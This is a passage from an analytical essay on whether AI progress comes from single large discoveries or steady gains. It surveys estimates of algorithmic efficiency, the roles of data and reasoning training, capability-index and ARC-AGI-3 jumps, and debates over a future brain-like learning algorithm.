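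Small experiments may also understate the value of the refinements. A commenter on another essay about algorithmic progress says that the public nanoGPT project got about a tenfold improvement from much the same changes, on a model with 124 million parameters. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits better algorithms with a 700-fold fall between 2019 and 2026 in the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, an OpenAI model. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so none of that gain came from abandoning the LSTM. Training time also falls when programmers use chips more efficiently, without any reduction in the number of operations. Even so, a 700-fold fall is hard to reconcile with the view that every advance after 2017 was minor.

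The two comparisons measure different things, and both could be right. It is well established that the transformer scales better than the LSTMs people have tested, but its exact share of later progress is much less certain.

### One invention or steady progress?

Forecasters usually describe algorithmic progress as a yearly rate. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used data on more than 200 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which is roughly a threefold reduction each year.

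Their method could not have revealed a jump. They adapted the power law for loss by assuming that the value of each unit of model size and data grows exponentially at a constant rate, which spreads the effect of one large invention over the whole period. They also tested versions in which the scaling exponents could change, and these fitted the data almost as well, so the data do not show whether progress came from a stream of new ideas or from a few ideas that worked better at scale.

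The choice of baseline can determine whether algorithms appear to improve at all. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same type of transformer every year, with more computation each time. It is a mixture of experts, a model that uses only a few of its many subnetworks for each word, and they assume this makes it twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. The developer's algorithms appear to improve by 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer, because they are always twice as efficient as that baseline.

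More recent estimates are higher, but they also cover more. Epoch AI lists a 2025 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues of sixfold a year, ranging from twofold to 50-fold across families of models. The review's own best guess, which includes the later stages of training, is tenfold a year.

The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. The analysis estimates that after someone first reaches a capability, the computation needed to match it falls 16-fold or about 60-fold a year, depending on how one averages the results. Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, because developers already know the goal is achievable and can train a small model on a larger one's output.

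Estimates for individual capability levels range from about twofold to about 30,000-fold a year, and one commenter on the full post took this spread as proof that the method is unreliable. The commenter also suspected that two inefficient models had inflated the results. Without those models, the higher figure fell to 44 and the lower one stayed at 16. The post's forecast for the following year is a 20-fold saving, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

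| Estimate | Saving per year | Time to a tenfold saving |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, at the scale of leading models | 2.1 | 37 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2012 to 2023 | about 3 | 25 months |
| Ho's 2025 estimate | 6 | 15 months |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 | 12 months |
| MIRI, lower figure, catching up | 16 | 10 months |
| MIRI, higher figure, catching up | 60 | 7 months |

All of these rates would produce a tenfold saving within about three years, so a tenfold difference between an old model and a new one is not evidence of a single great discovery. Progress may be much slower at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues, drawing on the work of Gundlach's team, give a rate of 1.5-fold a year for small models, and at that rate a tenfold saving takes almost six years.

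### Was it the data?

Much of the progress that forecasters attribute to algorithms may come from better training data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge argues that better data accounts for a large fraction, though not all, of recent progress. His main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model that performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2 despite having a practically identical architecture. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on large amounts of artificial text about mathematics, programming and other subjects that tests cover.

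He proposed testing the idea by training old and new designs on old and new data. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reported such an experiment in September 2026. The researchers trained models on different combinations of public model recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. They judged the models by their answers to fairly easy test questions. At $10^{19}$ operations, the newest data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

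The experiment supports Millidge's claim about recent years but doesn't measure the transformer's contribution, since even its oldest recipe, GPT-2's, used a transformer. It also offers little support for a single leap. The factor of 12 took six years and came from gathering more of the web, extracting text from it more cleanly and filtering out poor material. The gains from data and recipes also overlapped. Multiplying the two separate gains gives about 44, but their combined gain of 1.57 times a year compounds to only about 15 over the six years.

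Millidge's claim and the findings of Gundlach's team conflict less than they seem to. Loss measures how well a model predicts a particular body of text, and a developer can improve a model's test scores by training it on more relevant text without lowering its loss on the original text. One of Gundlach's co-authors, replying to a discussion of Millidge's essay, said the team had not claimed in their paper to explain improvements in capability generally. Architecture can therefore account for most of the fall in loss while data accounts for most of the recent rise in test scores.

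Data quality may also matter less in larger models. The Dwarkesh Podcast suggests that a small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, whereas a large one can learn from almost anything. It adds that better model designs mattered mainly because they made much larger training runs possible. This is especially true of the transformer, and an experiment that gives every design the same amount of computation cannot measure this benefit.

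### AlexNet

Image recognition had its own turning point five years before the transformer. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network called AlexNet in the annual ImageNet contest, in which programs identify the objects in photographs. Its error rate was about 16 percent, compared with about 26 percent for the previous year's winner. Much of the field switched to neural networks because of this result.

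AI Impacts nevertheless found no jump of ten years or more. The winning error rate had fallen by about 2.4 percentage points the year before, so AlexNet was only about three years ahead of that trend, which rests on just two earlier contests. AlexNet was also less of a single idea than its reputation suggests, because it combined a type of network from the 1980s with graphics chips, a very large set of labelled photographs and several newer training methods.

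According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that by 2019, matching AlexNet's performance took 44 times less computation. The breakthrough led later researchers to a more than tenfold gain, much as the first high-temperature superconductor did.

Here too, the size of the gain depends on the target. An old method can reach an easy target with some extra computation, so the new method looks only slightly better. If the target is hard enough, the old method may need an almost unlimited amount of computation, which makes the new method look almost entirely responsible for reaching it.

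### Would a later discovery have been a bigger jump?

The transformer is strong evidence that a single advance can reduce the computation needed by more than a factor of ten. One paper introduced it, it replaced a mature design, and by the best available estimate it reduced computation more than tenfold at the scale people were already using. But the immediate improvement in performance was modest. OpenAI released ChatGPT more than five years after the paper, when developers had vastly increased the size of training runs, collected more text and learned to turn a text predictor into a useful assistant.

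This spread was gradual because the transformer arrived when training runs were small, and its advantage grew along with them. In *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, imagines that nobody had discovered the transformer before 2026. Even a badly built first version might then have been 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, and a good one 1,000 times. Ngo's suggestion that a late discovery can make a larger jump holds for methods like this, whose advantage increases with scale.

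However, a delay that long is unlikely in a field with many researchers. Forethought points out that such a method becomes easier to notice as experiments grow, because even a clumsy version beats a carefully tuned rival. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of algorithms that perform worse than existing ones at small scale and better at large scale. A long delay is more likely for these, because few laboratories would pay for a huge test of an idea that had failed every small one. The reverse certainly happens. Epoch AI quotes an OpenAI researcher saying that many ideas look good in small tests and then fail in large ones.

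Mixture of experts may be a more recent example of a gain that grows with scale. Gundlach's team assumed that it reduces the computation needed by a factor of two at most, but Forethought cites one paper that estimates a sevenfold saving at $10^{22}$ operations and another that estimates a 20-fold saving at $10^{20}$. Both papers find that the saving increases with computation, though their estimates differ widely. If the higher estimate is right, this is a second tenfold gain from architecture. It hasn't arrived at one stroke either, since the basic idea is decades old and researchers are still working out how many experts a model should have and how to divide the work among them.

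## Reasoning models and the record scores of 2024 to 2026

The strongest recent candidate for a tenfold advance changed how developers train the transformer but kept its architecture. In September 2024 OpenAI released early versions of o1, the first reasoning model. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of steps before it answers, and its training rewards chains that end in correct answers.

### How reasoning training works

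A model trained only to predict text can imitate the look of a proof, but nothing in its training depended on whether the proof was right. Reinforcement learning makes training depend on correctness. The developer gives the model a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as answering a mathematics question or writing a program that has to pass certain tests. The model makes several attempts, a checker marks them, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely.

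DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published its version of the method in January 2025. It judges each attempt against the others on the same problem. If attempt $i$ earns a reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and gets two right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.7 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.6. The procedure then makes the steps in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely.

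If all eight attempts fail, the model learns nothing, because it has no successful attempt to favor. The method therefore needs a model that already solves some of the problems some of the time, which is probably one reason it was not widely adopted with earlier, weaker models. In one DeepSeek experiment that used no human-written solutions, a model's success rate on a hard school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent during training.

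### A tenfold gain in computation, with conditions

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, from August 2025, estimates how much computation this saved. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the test scores of OpenAI's GPT models against the computation used to train them. They used the curve to estimate how much computation GPT-4o, the likely predecessor of o1, would have needed to match o1's score, then divided that by the amount GPT-4o had actually used.

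On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the estimated gain in effective compute was about ninefold. A similar comparison of two of Anthropic's Claude models gave gains between 1-fold and 100-fold, with a central estimate of about tenfold. The reasoning models probably took less than 20 percent more computation to train. If these estimates are right, one new training method multiplied effective compute about tenfold in systems that the world's best-funded laboratories were already working hard to improve.

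But about half of the gain came from letting the model think for longer when somebody uses it. Epoch AI could separate this effect from that of the training in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because users can switch its extended thinking on and off. If a tenfold gain splits evenly, each part is a factor of about 3.2. Extended thinking also made the model write 10 to 20 times as much text, which the user pays for every time. On this evidence, the training alone was worth about a threefold saving.

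Epoch AI calls the estimates highly uncertain. They rest on few data points and on guesses about which older model each reasoning model was built from. The comparison also leaves out other improvements in algorithms, which could make the estimate for reasoning too low.

The gain varied a lot between tasks. Scores showed essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined, and rose by more than five percentage points on most of the others. Reasoning models did far better at competition mathematics but barely better at writing fiction or guessing a photograph's location. Whether a task's answers can be checked probably explains much of this pattern, though developers have also worked harder on mathematics.

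Epoch AI thinks reasoning was plausibly a bigger advance than the transformer, at least on the benchmarks it studied. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a 77-fold saving from the transformer at 2017 scale, which suggests the transformer was the bigger advance, but they measured how well models predict text rather than how well they answer questions.

### The jump on the Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a broader measure that combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Its scores are not capped at 100 percent, because harder tests are added over time. By convention, the scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It has no natural zero, so "ten times as high" is meaningless on it, but a jump can still be measured in years of past progress.

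Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record in June 2024 with 130.0. In December 2024, o1 scored 142.7. How large a jump those 12.7 points represent depends on the earlier rate of progress:

| Period that sets the rate | Points a year | Time to gain 12.7 points | Lead after subtracting the six months that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3 | 3.8 years | 3.3 years |
| Record-setting models without reasoning, 2023 to 2025 | 6 | 2.1 years | 1.6 years |
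| All records before April 2024 | 8.3 | 1.5 years | 1 year |
| Records after April 2024 | about 15 | 10 months | 4 months |

The bottom row makes o1 look ordinary, but its rate comes from a period that includes o1 and the models that copied its method, so it counts part of the advance as background progress. Testing whether o1 broke a trend requires a rate from before o1.

The top row has the opposite problem. It relies on very few records, and it starts from GPT-4, which was so far ahead of its rivals that it kept the lead for about a year. Epoch AI gives GPT-4's score a 90 percent range of 121 to 130, and if the true value was 121, the earlier rate was about 7 points a year instead of 3.3.

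It is fairer to compare o1 with the models that developers were still building without reasoning. By December 2024 the trend line for those models had reached about 134.3, so o1 was 8.4 points above it, or about 1.3 years ahead. That roughly matches the estimate in computation, since a tenfold increase in training computation takes fifteen to twenty months at recent growth rates. By either method, o1's lead is far short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for its list of discontinuities.

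The record also rose in stages. A smaller model, o1-mini, took it to 136.6 in September 2024, and o1 added another six points three months later. Other developers' results suggest that the method was not always worth as much as it was to OpenAI:

| Model before reasoning training | Reasoning model | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | o1 | 13.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.5 |
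| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.0 |

Each score is uncertain by several points, and developers made other changes between some of these models. The gap between DeepSeek's two models probably understates the gain from reasoning training, because V3 had already learned from the output of an earlier reasoning model. Still, the table suggests that reasoning training accounts for only part of o1's lead.

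The discovery did not keep OpenAI far ahead for long. DeepSeek-R1 came out about a month after o1 and scored only three points less. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), o1's lead was the second longest in the history of the index, but it lasted only three and a half months before Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ended it.

### A small jump and then a faster pace

Reasoning models seem to have sped up progress more than they produced a one-time jump in capability. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier data on each of four measures of AI capability, then tested how well each curve predicted later models. Two separate straight lines, one for models with reasoning and one for models without, best described three of the measures. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

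On the Capabilities Index, the trend line for reasoning models is 4.7 points above the line for models without reasoning in September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. That gap equals about nine months of progress at the old pace. The reasoning line then rises by 14 points a year and the other by 6, so the faster pace adds as much as the initial jump within about seven months. By June 2026, the faster pace accounts for roughly three-quarters of the gap, if models without reasoning would have kept improving at their old rate. Nobody can check that assumption, because almost every leading developer switched to reasoning.

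The gains after o1 came in many steps, as they did for superconductors after 1986. By June 2026, eleven later models had set new records on the index, and none beat the previous record by more than 3.2 points, which is less than three months of progress at the new rate. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then reached 167 in September 2026, a bigger step but still less than two points above the trend.

Part of the faster pace probably came from an overhang. Reasoning training used so little computation at first that developers could expand it much faster than training as a whole. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* reports a tenfold increase in the computation used for reasoning training between o1 and its successor o3, released four months later. The analysis predicted that this growth would slow to about fourfold a year once reasoning training took up most of the available computation, perhaps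 within a year. So far the index shows no slowdown.

The timing is a problem for this account. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change of pace, from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, to 8 April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. Even the latest date in its 90 percent range, which runs from March 2023 to August 2024, is too early. However, that analysis required the old and new trend lines to meet, which rules out a jump. If scores did jump in late 2024, this method would date the change of pace too early. The later analysis, which allowed for a jump, fits the scores without a change of pace before reasoning models arrived.

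It is also unclear how far this was a single advance. Over the same few months, developers relied more on reinforcement learning, let models write out their reasoning and used more computation for each answer. Epoch AI cannot separate the effects of these changes. Reinforcement learning is decades old, and people had been prompting models to reason step by step for years, so the new element was a combination that worked on a large scale.

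The fourth measure in Epoch AI's study, based on the WeirdML test, showed no acceleration. In WeirdML, models write programs to solve unusual machine-learning problems, with five attempts and no outside tools. The test has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change could have gone undetected. But the three measures that did show acceleration lean towards mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

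### Why scores can leap when ability does not

Since individual tests have a threshold, they can make progress look far more sudden than the index does. For its mathematics index, Epoch AI assumes that a model with ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $b$ correctly with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where $a$ measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Take $a = 1$ and let ability rise by two units at a time. Going from five units below the question's difficulty to three below lifts the success rate from 0.7 to 4.7 percent. Going from one unit below to one above lifts it from 27 to 73 percent. The improvement in ability is the same, but only the second would make headlines.

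Researchers began arguing about such leaps in 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of "emergent abilities", which smaller language models lacked and larger ones had. GPT-3 models, for example, scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until training reached about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations, and then improved sharply. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo traced many such leaps to how the tests were scored. They found that more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer.

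In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that performance on several tests stayed at the level of guessing until a model's loss fell below a certain value, even with smoother scoring. Some thresholds therefore seem to come from the models as well as from how the tests are scored. The loss still fell smoothly, so a forecaster who tracked it could have had some warning. The same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues showed that extra training on a task makes the ability appear in smaller models first, which let them predict some leaps in models that used up to four times as much computation.

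### ARC-AGI-3

The most dramatic leap of 2026 came on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March. The games have no instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal for themselves. People can solve all of them. The foundation reported these scores for AI models:

| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% |
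| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | September 2026 | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, harness with OpenAI's context management | September 2026 | 99.9% |

The score rose sixtyfold between the two Claude models. On the Capabilities Index, the same models scored 155.0 and 161.6, a difference of 6.6 points. They were released five and a half months apart, and at 14 points a year the index should rise by about 6.5 points in that time. So Anthropic's models were improving at the usual rate in general, while their results on this one test went from almost nothing to nearly a third of the maximum.

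The scoring rule magnifies the leap. For each level, the foundation divides the number of actions a person needs by the number the AI needs, and squares the result. A system that finished every level with 14 times as many actions as a person would score about 0.5 percent. If it cut that to 1.8 times as many, it would score about 31 percent, so an eightfold gain in efficiency would raise the score sixtyfold. Real models also fail to finish many levels, so their gain in efficiency could be more or less than eightfold. Once the test was public, developers could also train models on similar games, which would raise this score more than general ability.

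The foundation published both of GPT-6 Astra's scores on the same day for the same model, so training does not explain the difference between them. The scores came from different harnesses, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. The harness behind the higher score had features that OpenAI had designed to manage context, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. The foundation treats 62.7 percent as the figure to compare with other models.

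The new harness multiplied the score by 1.6, but the gain was more than 370 times when measured by the shortfall from a perfect score, which fell from 37.3 to 0.1 percent. The result resembles the repair of one weak step in Kremer's model of production. In a long game, a model that loses track of what it has already tried may fail even if it reasons well. The harness helped this much only because the model could already do nearly everything else.

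### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 again raised the question of whether a leap on one measure reflects a leap in ability. Anthropic said the model could find weaknesses in software on its own. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated that the model had a 50 percent chance of completing software tasks that take skilled people at least 16 hours. METR considers its current tests unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours.

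Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about language models, answered in May that the panic was misplaced and that Mythos Preview was close to the trend on Epoch AI's index. According to PulseAugur's *Gary Marcus*, he also considers a 50 percent success rate a low bar, doubts that software tasks represent human abilities in general, and suspects that some of the gain came from adding conventional software tools to the model.

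The point about the low bar is a fair warning against trusting the model with 16-hour tasks. It matters less to whether there was a jump, because the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time has also been doubling every few months. His point about tools is harder to dismiss after the ARC-AGI-3 results.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in May that Mythos Preview had exceeded both of the trends the institute tracks for cyber tasks. This finding differs from the index's but is compatible with it, because the index averages many abilities and a model can improve sharply in one without moving the average much.

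The leap in security work seems to have had effects outside the laboratory. *The Epoch Brief* reports that 21 large organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos Preview. Anthropic's partners had been using the model to search for such flaws. But the count also depends on how many people are searching and when they publish, so it does not measure the model's ability directly.

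Anthropic's own version of the Capabilities Index, which includes unpublished tests, also supports a modest jump in general ability. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the trend line through the company's earlier models, which had been gaining 13.6 points a year, so it was about five months ahead. The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* gives a larger figure by comparing growth rates before and after February 2026. Anthropic calculated that growth was 4.28 times as fast in the two months before Mythos Preview, which is equivalent to 8.6 months of progress at the earlier rate. But a growth rate over two months depends almost entirely on one model. When Anthropic started the comparison at an earlier model, the speed-up fell to 1.86 times.

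Claude Opus 4.7 followed nine days later and was only one point above the old line. According to the post, Mythos Preview was therefore probably an outlier. It may have been larger than Anthropic's other models, in which case much of its lead came from more spending rather than a new idea.

### What the developers have disclosed

Evidence from November 2026 points to another change of pace. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. They estimate that the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast on Anthropic's index since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent range 1.5 to 2.8). Even so, a year at 1.9 times the old speed puts Anthropic less than a year ahead of its old trend.

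The estimate depends on which models it covers. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that released models alone can support a case for a single step at Mythos Preview with no change of pace. He argues that this case fails once the data include models that Anthropic has built but not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company finished training three such models between July and October 2026. If he is right, the apparent jump at Mythos Preview was the start of faster progress.

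Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's figure falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different choices of analysis. METR suggests that the figure may be lower because Anthropic's index underrated the company's earlier models or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Epoch AI's public index, which rose in a straight line from late 2024 to June 2026, also shows little sign of a second acceleration.

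METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. It attributes most of the present speed-up to researchers' use of AI, a feedback loop that could raise the pace without any single discovery. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, but cannot say publicly what they were because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

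Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removals in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and could show other companies how to go faster. Anthropic had earlier credited its human researchers with the leap to Mythos Preview, also without giving details. OpenAI has never published the full training method for o1, and outsiders learned mainly from DeepSeek how such a model could work.

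A single discovery could therefore have contributed a good deal to recent progress without anyone outside the companies being able to tell. People with inside access may not know either. METR reports that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure what it meant.

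## A learning algorithm not yet found: the case for a future jump

Some researchers think the most important advance is one no company has made yet, even in secret. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes explains why he expects it to be a fairly simple, brain-like learning algorithm. He argues that whoever finds it will need little further research and little computing power to build a superintelligence, an AI that works things out much better and faster than people in almost every field. He guesses that this is probably 5 to 25 years away.

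### The brain as proof that it can be done

Byrnes starts by noting that people can found a company and build it up to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without another intelligent species assigning them tasks. AI systems in 2025 could do only parts of this work, and he expects that language models will never do all of it, whatever developers add to them. He states this belief without defending it in the essay.

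Since people can do this work, some algorithm can do it too. Byrnes looks for that algorithm in the cortex, which has about 100 million similar units. He thinks the cortex is more or less a single learning algorithm that starts out random and learns vision, language and reasoning. Neuroscientists disagree about how the cortex works, and the simulations they have built from their theories have no practical use today.

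The size of the genome supports part of this argument. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), an essay that disputes several of Byrnes's conclusions, puts the human genome at about 3 billion base pairs and the brain at about 150 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Each base pair can carry two bits, so there are about 25,000 synapses for every bit in the genome. Genes therefore cannot specify each connection and must instead encode rules for growing and learning. Those rules could still be very complicated, because 6 billion bits is 750 megabytes. The calculation shows that the algorithm is small compared with what it learns, but not that it rests on one idea.

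Byrnes also points to how general the result is. Eight billion people have basically the same brain design, and any of them can learn to pilot an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours. He expects a future AI to learn new jobs the same way, whereas developers of language models often have to collect examples or build practice environments for each new kind of work.

### How much computing power and research it would take

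Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could run such an AI at human speed and even train it from scratch. He expects training to take a thousandth of the computation used for language models in 2022. GPT-4, which OpenAI probably trained mostly in that year, took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, so the new system would take about $2 \times 10^{22}$. A single gaming card might need many months, but Byrnes expects researchers to use at least the equivalent of ten H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips. At about $10^{15}$ operations a second each, ten H100s would finish in 23 days if they never idled.

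The guess rests mainly on his view of what calculations the brain performs. Trends in language models do not support it, but they cannot refute it either, because a different algorithm can need a very different amount of computation, as the transformer did compared with the LSTM.

His estimate for research is just as low. Once the new method does anything that clearly looks like progress towards AGI, he expects superintelligence to take between zero and 30 more person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress in language models, puts the same gap at millions of person-years.

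### Why early versions would look unimpressive

A jump this large seems to require that nobody builds a half-good version first. Byrnes offers a reason why nobody would notice one. Language models get most of their ability by imitating human writing, which makes them useful quickly but, in his view, limits how far they can go beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to build up its own understanding. He compares it to AlphaZero, which began with random moves and had to work up to the level of a skilled human, but then needed very little extra work to go far beyond it.

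Children can also develop an ability that nobody around them has. Deaf children in Nicaragua, who had not grown up with a grammatical language, created a sign language with its own grammar. Byrnes takes this as evidence that imitation is the wrong way to think about how brains learn.

A new method will look worse in its early stage because language models have raised the standard, and it will attract little money or attention until it does something they can't. Until then, it might have a few profitable uses, perhaps in robotics, and a small group of enthusiasts. To do something language models can't, it must already use language and carry out difficult intellectual work. Byrnes thinks any obstacle that could stop it from becoming superintelligent would also have stopped it from getting that far.

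Gwern's *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting* proposes a training method with this pattern. Developers would train extremely large networks with unusually large and erratic adjustments. Gwern predicts that such a network would memorise little and perform poorly until near the end of training, then settle on a solution that works well on new problems. If so, a researcher who judged the method by its early results would give up on it.

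Byrnes also challenges people who expect slow progress to name an obstacle that would let the new method do impressive things but keep it from reaching superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of work. He can't think of one. If researchers did get stuck, he thinks they could draw on an overhang of knowledge in about 100,000 neuroscience papers, whose details would become much more useful once somebody understood the basic algorithm.

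### Others who think something is missing

AI Impacts calls a more general version of this reasoning the "one algorithm" argument. People can discover a simple technology in a few steps, perhaps only one. If the technology is also very valuable, each step should bring a lot of progress. Intelligence might be like this, since evolution found it fairly quickly. Some people also suspect that the thinking needed to play Go is nearly enough for a wide range of intellectual work. But researchers may already have the algorithm in today's neural networks and need only more hardware and some adjustments, in which case there is no discovery left to cause a jump.

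In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the related claim that AI could cross a critical level of ability beyond which its effects grow much faster. Like the threshold in human culture, this one could be crossed without a new discovery.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks a new approach is necessary. He argues that predicting text does not teach a system how the physical world behaves, and wants AI to learn, largely from video, an internal model of the world that it can use to plan. He agrees with Byrnes about the limits of language models but, unlike Byrnes, expects progress towards human-level AI to be gradual.

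Doubts about current methods are common even inside the large companies. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, report a fairly broad consensus that today's methods are not enough for human-level AGI. But they expect many of the missing abilities, such as learning continually after training, to come from changes to the current approach that large teams are already working on. They reserve the term "paradigm shift" for more dramatic changes, such as a completely new architecture. The consensus is weak support for Byrnes, because developers could fill many of the gaps without a new algorithm.

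Genewein and colleagues think the effects of a true paradigm shift are nearly impossible to predict, and that one would probably come after researchers had reached the limits of the current approach. If they are right, the old trend would have flattened by the time the new method arrived, so even a modest advance would equal many years of progress at the recent rate. AlphaGo's lead also equals many years of progress when measured against a stalled trend.

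### Simple ideas that people overlooked

A much better method could exist even though nobody has found it yet. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much profit at stake, but he gives examples of ideas that people could have had much earlier, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 and, more tentatively, the nuclear chain reaction.

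These examples show that simple ideas can go unnoticed for a long time. Only the chain reaction, however, brought a more than tenfold improvement in something experts were already trying to improve. AI Impacts argues that simplicity alone does not make a jump likely, because society has invented many simple things and large jumps are still rare. The group would find the argument for a jump compelling if intelligence were unusually simple even for an invention, and if very simple inventions tended to cause jumps. Byrnes offers evidence for the first condition but little for the second.

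He is more convincing when he argues that an idea can be hard to find without being complicated. Mathematicians have been offered a million dollars for decades to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and nobody knows whether the proof will be long or short. Experts were confused about how to infer causes from statistics until Judea Pearl and others produced an elegant framework. The billions of dollars spent on AI therefore do not rule out an important idea that is short but hard to find.

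### Greenblatt's reply: weaker versions come first

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in reply to *Foom & Doom 1* that somebody will have a less efficient version of the method before anybody has the complete one. Developers now have enormous computing clusters, so they could make that version work by running it on far more hardware. He expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a large cluster to train a system that can automate big parts of AI research.

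Greenblatt thus names the obstacle that Byrnes asked for. The first version that matches top human experts might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and closing that gap would take a lot of research. If efficiency improved threefold a year, which is one estimate for language models, that would take more than six years. A young method could improve faster, but its first expert-level version could still be far less efficient than the brain.

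He also doubts that a learning algorithm with a simple core would be quick to develop. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, yet researchers took many years to make them as good as they are.

Developers might also combine the new method with imitation. If a partly finished brain-like system also learned from human writing, it could become useful sooner, and its benefits would blend into the existing trend. Byrnes thinks imitation would get in the way. He imagines a student, Alice, with a device in her brain that makes her repeat whatever Bob says in a given situation. Without the device, she might notice that she didn't understand Bob and ask what he meant. Greenblatt replies that language models do more than repeat, since training on random computer code makes them better at many other things.

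This is a strong objection, because the companies with the most computing power would have good reason to try combining the two methods. It fails if the methods don't work well together, which nobody can test until at least part of the new algorithm exists.

### One idea or twenty

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen also doubts that language models will soon become AGI, but his conclusion is nearly the opposite of Byrnes's. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a debate with the researcher Abram Demski, he argues that a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas. He says evolution found them through a vast search that tested each design over whole lifetimes, while people have found few so far. If he is right, no single discovery will produce a superintelligence.

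A commenter on Byrnes's post supposes that the brain uses 20 innovations. Evolution keeps a change only if it helps at the time, so each innovation should have been useful before the later ones existed. Researchers who found a few of the 20 might then have a weak or very expensive AGI and still need years to find the rest. The commenter admits that one innovation could still account for most of the value.

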